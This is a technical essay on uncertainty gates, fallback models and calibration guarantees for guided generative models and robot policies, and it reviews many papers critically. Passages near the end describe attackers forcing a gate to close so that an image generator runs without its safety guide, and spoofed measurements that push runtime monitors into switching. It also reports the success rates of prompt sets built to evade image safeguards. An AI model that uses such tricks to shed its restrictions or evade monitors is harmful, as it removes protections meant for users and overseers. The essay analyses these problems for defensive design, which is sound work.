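guided mean = μ_u + β · (μ_c − μ_u)

The threshold is τ, and δ sets how gradually the gate opens. Sun and Cheng normally use β_max = 1 and a δ between 1 and 2. A high score opens this gate because it measures evidence for the guide, not uncertainty about it. With τ = 5.6 and no evidence yet, the weight is about 0.004 if δ is 1 and 0.06 if δ is 2.

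To choose τ, they pick a target rate α, such as 10%, and calibrate:

1. Run the sampler 3,000 to 5,000 times on held-out states and record the final evidence from each run.
2. Set τ to the value that a fraction α of the runs reach.
3. Repeat with the new threshold, because changing τ also changes the sampler. They do this six times by default.

### What the calibration bounds

Sun and Cheng prove that, with probability at least 1 − ζ over the calibration runs,

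P(final ℓ ≥ τ) ≤ α + √(log(2/ζ) / 2n)

where n is the number of runs. With 5,000 runs and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.019. A target of 10% then becomes a guarantee of 11.9%, which is still useful. But a target of 0.1%, the lowest that Sun and Cheng tried, becomes a guarantee of 2.0%, twenty times the target. Reducing the second term to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million runs.

Much of this slack comes from the inequality used in the proof, which covers every possible threshold at once. A calculation for only the chosen threshold would guarantee about 0.2% with the same 5,000 runs and confidence level. Sample size is therefore a smaller problem than it appears from the formula.

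The bound's scope is more of a limitation. It covers false openings, which are runs where the evidence reaches the threshold even though the background head is the correct model, and it assumes that new states come from the same distribution as the calibration states. It doesn't depend on whether the guide's action would have been worse. It also excludes partial guidance, so a run that ends just below τ doesn't count as an opening, even though its guidance weight was close to one half.

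The background hypothesis also differs from what the calibration procedure simulates. If the background head alone generated the draws, the average of e^ℓ would be exactly 1, so at most a fraction e^{−τ} of runs could end at or above τ. For a target of 10%, calibration would then give a threshold of at most about 2.3. On a simulated hopping robot, Sun and Cheng's threshold for that target was 5.6. It was probably higher because their algorithm leaves the gate on during calibration, so some draws come partly from the good head and raise the evidence.

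In the same experiment, only 0.05% of runs reached the threshold, compared with the target of 10%. This would make sense if Sun and Cheng measured that rate using draws from the background head alone. They report that the measured rate closely followed the target in their main experiments.

A hard gate would have a simpler guarantee. Until it opens, every draw comes from the background head, so the probability that it ever opens is at most e^{−τ}. This bound needs no calibration and holds in every state, including unfamiliar ones. But it also holds in states where the guide is excellent, so the protection comes from rarely using the guide in any state.

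### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence tends to rise or fall depending on how far the gate is already open. Sun and Cheng show that the average change in ℓ at one step is

(μ_c − μ_u) · (m − midpoint) / σ²

where m is the mean that the sampler actually uses and the midpoint is halfway between the two heads' means. Without any extra value guidance, m is μ_u + β(μ_c − μ_u), so m minus the midpoint is (β − ½)(μ_c − μ_u). The average change is therefore

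(β − ½) · ‖μ_c − μ_u‖² / σ²

Suppose the heads' means are 0.4σ apart at each of 50 steps. With the gate closed, the evidence falls by an average of 0.08 per step, or 4 over the whole run. With the gate fully open, the evidence rises by the same amount, and at a weight of one half its average change is zero. The standard deviation over the run is about 2.8, so a few lucky draws can open the gate, and the guide's own draws then tend to keep it open.

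People normally use a likelihood ratio to work out where data came from. Here the sampler generates the data itself, which is like tossing a coin you know to be fair and treating the results as evidence that it is biased. The robot's surroundings affect the ratio only through the two heads' predictions. The calculation doesn't compare the current state with the training data, so the gate doesn't test whether that state is unfamiliar.

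The gate could even open more often in unfamiliar states. With a hard gate and a threshold of 2.3, I expect a gap of 0.1σ at each of 50 steps to open the gate in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and a gap of 0.4σ at each step to open it in about 7%.

If the two heads disagree more in states that neither has learned well, the gate would open most where the guide is least reliable. Sun and Cheng didn't measure this.

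The Neyman-Pearson theorem shows that no other test with the same false-alarm rate is better than a likelihood-ratio test at recognizing runs that come from the good head. This guarantee doesn't apply to the gate, because the theorem concerns a verdict on a completed run from one of two fixed sources, while the gate has to act during the run and changes the source by acting.

### Actions outside the recorded data

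Sun and Cheng also derive a bound on out-of-support actions, which are actions unlike any in the recorded data for similar states. The argument splits the runs by whether the evidence reached the threshold:

P(out of support) ≤ P(ℓ ≥ τ) + P(out of support, given ℓ < τ)

Calibration makes the first term about α. Sun and Cheng then assume that the second is about zero, so the whole bound is about α. This amounts to assuming that the background head almost never produces an out-of-support action and that partial guidance below the threshold does no harm. The first assumption is the more doubtful one in an unfamiliar state.

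The paper's measurements contradict the bound. On the hopping robot with a target of 1%, no run reached the threshold, but 2.0% of actions were out of support. This measure of support is approximate because it compares each action with those recorded in the 50 most similar states and uses a percentile as the cut-off.

The gap was larger in a stress test where Sun and Cheng doubled the background head's noise during sampling without recalibrating. The share of runs reaching the threshold stayed within all three targets of 10%, 5% and 1%, but about 19% to 20% of actions were out of support. With the 10% target, the return (the total reward) fell from 361 to 128. When they tripled the noise, the calibration also failed, and 14.9% of runs reached the threshold set for 10%.

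A further result gives a condition under which the gated policy achieves at least as much reward as value guidance, which follows the critic's gradient. The critic's value estimates must be higher for the gated actions than for the value-guided ones, by a margin that covers the critic's errors. This condition is hard to meet because value guidance chooses actions to raise those estimates.

### Results on simulated robots

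Sun and Cheng tested the gate on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot behaviour. The "medium-replay" data come from a policy's training history, and the "medium" data come from a partly trained policy. For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest average return.

| Data | Return, gate | Return, value guidance | Out of support, gate | Out of support, value guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
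| Hopper, medium-replay | 329 | 363 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 558 | 598 | 1.1% | 13.1% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 315 | 373 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Hopper, medium | 744 | 1,176 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,526 | 4,404 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Walker2d, medium | 568 | 2,282 | 10.8% | 5.3% |

On the medium-replay data, the gate had a somewhat lower return but produced far fewer out-of-support actions. On Walker2d with medium data, it did worse on both measures, with a quarter of the return and twice as many out-of-support actions. Sun and Cheng suggest that the setting with the best return there used a high α, so the gate opened often but did not provide the benefit of the critic's gradient.

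Combining the gate with value guidance gave the highest average return on all six datasets, but it beat value guidance alone by only about 1% to 7%. The combination also had 25 possible settings, compared with five for each method alone, which gives it an advantage when only the best setting counts.

The table has no results for the background head alone, so it doesn't show whether the low out-of-support rates come from the gate's decisions or from a conservative default model whose output the guide rarely changes.

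### Copying a baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, an older method introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), bases its fallback on evidence from the environment. It starts with a baseline policy and a fixed set of recordings of that policy in use, and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

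Suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the recordings contain them 40, 3 and 25 times, and N is 10. The second action keeps its probability of 0.3. The other 0.7 goes entirely to the first or the third action. In a state that never occurs in the recordings, every count is zero, so the policy is exactly the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by no more than

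(4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2·S·A·2^S / ζ)) − estimated improvement

Here V is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in a model built from the recordings.

The resulting bound is very loose. One of the tests uses a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a maximum return of 1 and γ = 0.95. With N = 10 and 95% confidence, the first term is about 181, although no policy can fall short by more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require raising the threshold N to about 33 million records for each pair of state and action.

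*More for Less* (2023) points out that the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) gives a bound that depends only on the state–action pairs with enough records. *Deep SPI* (2025) derives improvement guarantees for policies that use learned world models.

In practice, SPIBB worked with small thresholds. Laroche and colleagues repeated their grid experiment 100,000 times with different recordings and averaged the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but often learned disastrous policies, because an action recorded once or twice can look good by luck. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions for low thresholds on the smallest datasets. But when the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary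 reinforcement learning did better.

One variant of the algorithm can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but cannot raise it. It lacks the original's guarantee, but it was safer in most of the tests and usually earned more reward.

Exact counts also fail when states are continuous, since the same state almost never occurs twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities to recorded states. Training without the fallback made the policy worse than the baseline on average. A threshold of 1 was enough to improve the average, and a threshold of 8 also improved the worst 10% of runs. The theorem doesn't cover these approximate counts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to systems with continuous states, where most guided models operate.

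### Calibration and exchangeable data

Conformal calibration gives much tighter guarantees and needs no list of states, but it requires exchangeable data. Data points are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition, but measurements that drift over time do not.

Suppose developers have 99 calibration scores and the new input's score is exchangeable with them. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of being above the 90th-lowest calibration score, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how bad the model is.

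Calibration limits a different error depending on which inputs developers use. If they calibrate on 99 familiar inputs and the gate closes above the 90th-lowest score, it will close on about 10% of new familiar inputs. This limits false closings but not false openings. To limit false openings, developers need 99 inputs on which the guide made the output worse. A gate that opens only below the tenth-lowest of those inputs' scores will open on about 10% of new inputs of the same kind.

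*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) applies similar reasoning to treatment decisions. For each person, its method tests the hypothesis that treatment would turn a good outcome into a bad one, and assigns treatment only if the conformal p-value is at most α. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method uses a substitute outcome. Developers of a generative model can compare both cases directly by running the model on the same input with and without the guide.

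The guarantee covers only images of the same kind as the harmful calibration images. If those all show foxes, it doesn't extend to bears or X-rays.

Some results measure how much of the guarantee survives a change in the data. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For independent data, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that its prediction sets contain the true answer with probability at least

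1 − 2α − 2 · (average distance between the calibration and test distributions)

With α = 0.05, an average distance of 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 90% to 70%, and an average distance of 0.45 or more leaves nothing guaranteed. Two distributions that never produce the same input have a distance of 1. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating this distance as impractical without knowing the two probability densities, so developers can't easily check how much of the guarantee remains.

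Slow drift is easier to handle. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives recent data more weight, which keeps the loss of coverage small if the distribution changes gradually. After a sudden change, the loss becomes small only after many new data points have arrived, but a gate has to work on the first unfamiliar input, before any such data exist.

### Limiting how far the guide can move the output

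Calibration can also set a limit on the guide's influence instead of a threshold for an uncertainty score. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and an optimized one, and cap each action's probability at c times its probability under the safe policy. They then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With c = 2, three actions might change as follows:

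| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A very small c gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. To choose c, Prinster and colleagues use losses recorded under the safe policy. They reweight each loss by how much more or less likely its action would be under the capped policy, and add the worst possible loss for the action still to come. They start with a small c and raise it as long as the estimated risk stays within the user's tolerance α.

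Their theorem limits the average loss to

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were different. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

In a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible without the cap. The cap limited that share, and with tolerances above 0.6 the search also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

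The guarantee assumes that the safe policy already meets the tolerance and that the mix of inputs stays the same. It also covers only the average risk across inputs, so it can hold even when risk is high on rare unfamiliar ones, as in the loss identity. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating if the inputs start to change.

The cap limits how much more likely any action can become than under the safe policy, and this limit doesn't depend on calibration. In the table, the probabilities add up to 0.5 before rescaling, so no action can become more than 2/0.5 = 4 times as likely. If the safe policy takes a dangerous action 1% of the time on that input, the capped policy takes it at most 4% of the time, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. However, the multiplier varies between inputs and is largest where the two policies disagree most.

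### Limits on learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

A stronger guarantee would need a detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs of every kind after training only on familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no such detector exists in general. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

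Overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one obstacle to guaranteeing detection. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In one case, unfamiliar inputs are concentrated between 8 and 10, and a good detector should flag that range. In another, they lie between 20 and 30, and flagging anything below 10 only creates errors. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can learn which rule is right.

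Out-of-distribution detection can remain unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for a broad range of detectors, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to detectors of any form. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs might lie.

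Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions that make detection possible. One is that unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance from the familiar ones. If that distance is 1, a detector can accept every input within 1 of a training example and flag the rest. It then accepts no unfamiliar inputs, and false alarms become rarer with more training examples, though the number needed to cover the familiar inputs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Detection is also learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and either the familiar or the unfamiliar ones have sufficiently smooth densities. These conditions may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks whose unfamiliar images are clearly different.

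Replacing the yes-or-no detector with a continuous score doesn't avoid the limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that a single score also discards information, because different input distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. With Mahalanobis distance, for example, inputs could all move to one side of the training data while their distances from the centre stayed the same, and a developer monitoring only the scores would see no change.

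These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a gate has a narrower task. It can leave the guide on for unfamiliar inputs that the guide handles well, and it can be useful without being the best possible detector. Developers can also limit the claim to kinds of unfamiliar input they can describe, such as new camera angles or a new type of sensor, and measure false openings on examples of each.

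## What if the default model is the wrong thing to fall back to?

An accurate uncertainty score shows when to stop using the guide, but the outcome then depends on the default model. That model may also lack relevant training, or it may produce harmful outputs that the guide was there to prevent. Switching between the two can also cause harm. A better score won't solve these problems because they don't come from errors in the score.

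### Inputs that neither model has learned

GPDP's fallback makes sense only in states that occur in the default policy's training data. Horprasert and colleagues warn that the default policy may be unreliable in other states.

The paper's fall-recovery test probably doesn't meet the paper's own condition for a reliable fallback. In the standard version of this simulator, an attempt ends as soon as the robot drops too low or leans too far, so the recordings would show robots starting to fall but few or none getting up. The paper's stated aim, for a robot to recover from a fall without training for it, also conflicts with that condition.

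A gate that uses only the guide's uncertainty can't detect when the default model is the wrong fallback. It would need a second score that compares the input with the default model's training data.

| Input is familiar to the guide | Input is familiar to the default model | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Use the guide |
| Yes | No | Use the guide, but check the result |
| No | Yes | Use the default model alone |
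| No | No | Use a separate fallback, or give no output |

### Training the fallback in advance

Developers can also train the default model for the situations in which the gate will close. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. The camera's information is the guide. The default model is the same walking policy without the camera, using only body sensors that measure things like joint angles and the direction of gravity.

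The training has three parts:

1. In simulation, a teacher policy learns to walk with an exact map of the terrain. On ordinary terrain, the map is missing in about 40% of attempts, so the teacher also learns to walk without it.
2. A student policy learns to copy the teacher using depth images instead of the map. When an image is corrupted, the student copies what the teacher does without the map.
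3. A gate learns to output a number near 1 for clean images and near 0 for corrupted ones. When it closes, it replaces the camera's features with zeros.

The table shows how often three versions of the robot crossed simulated terrain with badly corrupted images, as a percentage of 100 attempts.

| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher always had the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
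| Teacher practised without it, no gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Full system | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Practice without the map made by far the biggest difference. The gate and its uncertainty estimate together added about 14 percentage points on average.

The gate worked less well on kinds of corruption that weren't used in training. It detected 96.9% of corrupted inputs when the kind of corruption was used in training, but only 76.0% when the images had unfamiliar stripes or reflection-like patches. It rejected fewer than 1% of clean inputs in both tests. AUROC barely changed, from 0.999 to 0.995, although the share of missed corruptions rose almost eightfold.

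On the real robot, covering the camera caused no failures, but with motion blur on stairs the robot succeeded in three of five attempts at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. The blur was made by averaging successive images, and the averaged images may have looked normal enough to keep the gate open. The results don't show whether the gate or the walking policy caused the failures.

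This fallback covers only ordinary terrain. The robot can't jump across a gap it can't see, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues never hid the map on such obstacles during training. Yet the policy's uncertainty estimate rises during a jump even when the camera is working, because the edges of the gap move out of view. A gate that used only this estimate could close in mid-air, when the robot has no fallback. PROOF's trained gate also uses other information, and wrongly closed in only 0.4% of steps on these obstacles.

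### Handing over to a conventional method

A fallback can be a conventional optimiser instead of a learned model. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained a controller to run the generators, batteries and voltage equipment of a simulated local electricity network. When the controller is too uncertain, an optimiser takes over and calculates the cheapest settings for the current time step from equations that describe the network and its limits.

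The uncertainty score is the disagreement between several copies of a critic, each of which predicts a distribution of future rewards. To set the threshold, Zhang collected held-out states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference policy, then chose the 10th percentile of those states' scores. The optimiser should therefore take over in about 90% of such states.

With this threshold, the system handed over to the optimiser in 75.8% of held-out test episodes, which removed 94.0% of the extra penalties for breaking the network's limits in critical states. Using the 20th percentile lowered these figures to 61.5% and 88.0%. The learned controller's advantage is its speed, but with the first, stricter threshold it ran without help in only about a quarter of the episodes.

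Zhang's results also show that a score can detect unfamiliar conditions without showing where a fallback is needed. Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar episodes with an AUROC of 0.97, close to the critics' 0.97 to 0.99. But its rank correlation with how much reward the learned controller lost was −0.16, compared with 0.61 for the critics' score.

The optimiser has no training data, but it can still be wrong. If a damaged cable makes conditions unfamiliar to the learned controller, it may also make the optimiser's equations inaccurate. The optimiser also plans only one step at a time, so it doesn't save battery power for an evening peak in demand.

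Other systems choose a fallback when they need one. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two that do this with large pretrained models. AESOP selects a fallback strategy for a robot, and FORTRESS generates a new one. FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it stays away from known kinds of failure, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

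### When the guide is a safety restriction

Some guides exist to stop the default model from producing harmful content. If the gate closes on an unfamiliar input, it removes this protection where the model's behaviour is least known.

Engineers say a system *fails open* if it keeps running without its protection, and *fails closed* if it stops. The terms are easy to confuse here because closing the gate on a safety guide makes the system fail open.

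Safe Latent Diffusion is a safety guide for image generators. At each denoising step, it compares the noise prediction for an unsafe concept, such as nudity, with the prediction for an empty caption, and pushes the image away from that concept. The guide switches off wherever the prediction for the prompt doesn't seem close to the unsafe concept. The default model is then the ordinary generator, which still follows the prompt.

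In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) compared this guide with their own, which estimates how unsafe a prompt is and concentrates on the relevant parts of the image. The table gives the average percentage of images that four detectors marked as unsafe. I2P contains prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the other sets contain prompts written to get around safeguards.

| Prompts | No safety guide | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | SP-Guard |
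|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 25.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 78.5 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.3 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| UnlearnDiff | 27.2 | 13.4 | 15.1 |

If developers added an uncertainty gate to SP-Guard and it turned off guidance for a random 30% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, the share of unsafe images would rise from about 25% to 41%. The gate might turn off guidance more often than that, because prompts written to defeat safeguards often contain odd strings of words. Even if the gate correctly flagged these prompts as unfamiliar, turning off guidance would still produce more unsafe images.

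Existing safety guides usually have a gate of a different kind, which checks whether the restriction is needed. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, estimate how strongly an unwanted concept is present by comparing two squared distances:

(prompt's prediction − empty caption's prediction)² − (prompt's prediction − unwanted concept's prediction)²

Suppose that for one pixel the prompt's prediction is 1.0 and the empty caption's is 0.4. If the unwanted concept's prediction is 0.9, the result is 0.35, which suggests the concept is present. If that prediction is instead 0.2, the result is −0.28. The full method weights and combines such values over the whole image and the denoising steps so far. If the total is at or below a threshold, the next step uses the ordinary model's prediction unchanged. If the total is higher, the guidance weight grows with the excess.

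This rule leaves harmless images alone, so failing open makes sense when the estimate is accurate. But the estimate can also be low because the method has missed the concept, and the method falls back to the unguided model in that case too. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes earlier safety guidance as effective when the unsafe content is explicit and matches the concept that developers chose, conditions that disguised requests don't meet.

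The alternative is to fail closed. *SafeGuider* (2025) contrasts its method, which steers unsafe prompts towards safe images, with external filters that reject the prompt and return a black image. Failing closed on every unfamiliar prompt would prevent some harmful images, but people with harmless, unusual requests would get nothing.

Developers can also give the safety guide its own weight and let the uncertainty gate control only the other guides. An unfamiliar prompt might then switch off a guide for artistic style but leave the safety guide on. Constant safety guidance can also reduce image quality, though. On ordinary prompts, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion worsened FID from 19.4 to 33.9, while SP-Guard worsened it only to 20.8.

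Another approach is to build the restriction into the default model. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when a gate removes a steering vector. Image generators can be given extra training to make them forget unwanted concepts, which is called *unlearning*. But *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adding a safety guide to an unlearned model helps little and can even make results worse. The model can still produce harmful images, but it no longer responds to the words that name the unwanted concept, and the guide relies on those words. Developers therefore need to test the guide again after changing the default model.

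### Harm from switching

PROOF uses *hysteresis*, or separate thresholds for opening and closing the gate, to stop a noisy score from switching it back and forth. An open gate closes when its output falls below 0.5, and a closed gate reopens only when its output reaches 0.8.

Suppose the output is 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.6, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.85 at successive steps. With a single threshold of 0.5, the gate switches four times. With hysteresis, it closes at the third step and reopens at the last, but the robot then walks without its camera at the fourth and sixth steps, when the image may already be usable.

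PROOF also avoids partial weights. During training, the teacher's policy always received either the full terrain information or zeros, so half-strength features would themselves be an unfamiliar input.

A fallback can also go out of date. In *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) studied a drone that estimates its heading relative to a ground vehicle from the vehicle's position and size in the camera image. Their gate accepts a new prediction only if the vehicle looks large enough and recent predictions agree. The system has no separate default model, and the simplest fallback when the gate closes is to repeat the last command.

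They compared this with a *bounded blend*, which moves the command part of the way towards the new prediction:

new command = (1 − α) · previous command + α · prediction

The fraction α takes one value for short closures and another for long ones. The table shows the average error of the commands in degrees, without noise and at the highest noise level for each type.

| Condition | Predictions accepted by the gate | No gate | Gate, repeat last command | Gate, bounded blend |
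|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 96% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise in the vehicle's apparent size | 54% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Noise in the vehicle's position | 1.6% | 0.75 | 3.22 | 0.50 |

The gate itself worked as intended in the noisiest case. The few predictions it accepted had an average error of 0.44 degrees, compared with 0.75 for all predictions. But it accepted so few that the repeated command soon no longer matched the true heading, and the average error was more than four times as large as with no gate. The blend used the same gate decisions and reduced the error to 0.50 degrees.

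The gate with the blend beat the system without a gate only in that last case, and the improvement may come mostly from smoothing. The added noise was random and independent at each step, so averaging cancels much of it. With α = 0.2, blending would reduce the typical size of such errors to a third. Blending every prediction without a gate would be a useful control. Smoothing wouldn't help if a knocked camera shifted every prediction the same way. The test also used recorded data, so a bad command couldn't send the drone off course and make the next prediction harder.

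Switching can also come too late within a single output. Guidance has little effect near the end, so if a safety gate turns guidance off early and back on in the last few steps, the unsafe content may already be in place. Turning guidance off late can also leave a robot's default policy to finish a plan that the guide has made unlike the ones the policy was trained on.

One solution is to switch models only between outputs. In the robot system *AEGIS* (2026), a weaker policy is in control by default, and a gate hands risky steps to a stronger one. Control changes only between chunks of actions, and the system limits how much the stronger policy can be used in each attempt. Waiting for the next chunk avoids changing course in the middle of a movement, but if a chunk lasts one second, help may come nearly a second late.

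### Forcing the gate to close

An attacker who wants the unguided output can alter an input to make it look unfamiliar. This may be easier than making an input look familiar, because there are many more ways to be unusual. The gate then correctly falls back to the unguided model, but the attacker has controlled when that happens.

In Zhang's experiments, simulated attacks changed sensor readings to make an electricity controller's decisions worse, and the controller's uncertainty generally rose as the attacks continued. This rise helps detect an attack, but it also means that false readings can trigger the fallback. In that system, the fallback is a slower optimiser that is still designed to keep the network within its limits. If a safety guide on an image generator had a similar trigger, an attacker could use it to get the generator without its restriction.

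*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a similar problem in mobile phone networks. A learned controller manages the load on each cell, and a monitor switches to a verified fallback when the load gets too far from its target. Some of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker may control. In a simulated attack, a safe state and an unsafe state produced identical measurements, so no monitor could distinguish them using only those measurements.

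A monitor that relied on the safe explanation of the measurements never switched, and the deviation reached about 53 times the limit. Another switched as soon as the measurements became ambiguous, at step 5, and the deviation peaked at 0.23 of the limit. A third checked every state that could explain the measurements and switched when the worst of them came too close to the limit. This happened at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 0.58 of the limit.

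The third monitor avoids unnecessary switches without losing safety, but an attacker who can push the network far enough towards its limit can still trigger the fallback at will. The monitor then prevents an unsafe state by giving up the better controller, which is worthwhile only if the fallback is itself safe.

The main defence is therefore to make the default model acceptable without the guide. Any restriction that must always apply should be built into the default model or enforced by a separate check that the gate can't switch off. Measurements that outsiders can't influence make false readings easier to detect, but they don't remove the need for a safe fallback. A limit on the number of fallbacks could help an attacker, who might use up the allowed fallbacks and then cause a real failure.

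### Tests for a default model

Before relying on a gate, developers can test the default model in the conditions where the gate will use it:

1. Run it on the inputs that the gate rejects, and compare the results with those of the guided model and any separate fallback. Its average performance on ordinary inputs is not enough.
2. Break whatever the gate is supposed to detect, and check that the default model doesn't depend on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one sensor or timing failure can undermine both the check on an action and the fallback.
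3. Switch the guide off for every input, including adversarial ones, and check whether the outputs are still acceptable.
4. Start the default model from the states and half-finished outputs that the guide leaves behind.
5. Force the gate to close at different stages, stay closed for a long time and switch repeatedly.

The fourth test matters because a system can be safe when the fallback takes over but already beyond recovery. Suppose a deviation grows by 48% at each step, as in one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, and the limit is 1. The fallback can reduce the deviation by at most 0.24 per step. From 0.5, the deviation grows to 0.74 and the fallback brings it back to 0.5. From 0.6, it grows faster than the fallback can reduce it and passes the limit at the fifth step. A gate that closes at 0.6 therefore closes too late, even though 0.6 is well within the limit. For this reason, Al-Eryani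 requires the fallback to have more control over the system than the policy it replaces.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans for recovery during normal operation. The example is a drone that navigates by camera. The obvious fallback when the camera fails is to land, which is dangerous above a busy road. At every step, the controller plans both a normal course and a fallback course that ends somewhere the drone can stay safely without its camera. Both plans begin with the same action, so the drone can still follow the rest of the fallback course if the camera fails immediately afterwards.

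In simulation, the drone slowed down before a road until it found a course that would let it land on the far side if the camera failed. Another controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and it crash-landed the drone in the road. Whether the fallback was safe depended on what the drone did while its camera was working. The method's guarantee assumes that the body sensors remain accurate and that the monitor detects the camera failure in time.

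These tests need many runs if failures are serious. In most conditions, the real PROOF robot succeeded in five out of five attempts, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without failure, and those runs must represent the conditions in which the gate will close.

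## When is it better to give no answer?

If neither the guided model nor the default model is reliable on an input, the system can abstain by giving no output or by handing the case to a person or another system. Researchers call this *selective prediction*.

Users can tell when a system gives no answer, but they may not notice when it falls back to an unguided model. When MERA "abstains" from steering, the default model still produces an output, and a forecast made without the guide can look just like one made with it.

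### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow described the trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs. The resulting rule is to answer only if the probability of being right is above a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with giving no answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, turn this into a score. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one earns −τ and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

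p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

The model should therefore answer when p is greater than τ. With τ = 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 to the score and a mistake subtracts 0.85, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 85% likely to be right. If a test gives no points for either a mistake or an abstention, τ is zero and even a wild guess is worthwhile.

Two measures describe how a selective system performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model ranks its answers to ten questions by confidence. The top five are right, one of the next three is wrong, and the last two are wrong. If the model gives only the top five answers, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 0%. Giving eight raises these to 80% and 12.5%, and giving all ten raises them to 100% and 30%. The *risk-coverage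 curve* plots selective risk against coverage.

Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, can be high even when few users get a wrong answer. If a system answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, only 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, but the selective risk is 50%.

### Guide, default model or no output?

A gated system can choose among three options for each input. Let q be the probability that the input is unfamiliar to the guide, and suppose the expected losses are:

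- with guidance, 0.05 + 0.35q
- without guidance, 0.15 + 0.15q
- with no output, 0.25

| q | Guided | Unguided | No output | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | Guided |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Unguided |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 | No output |

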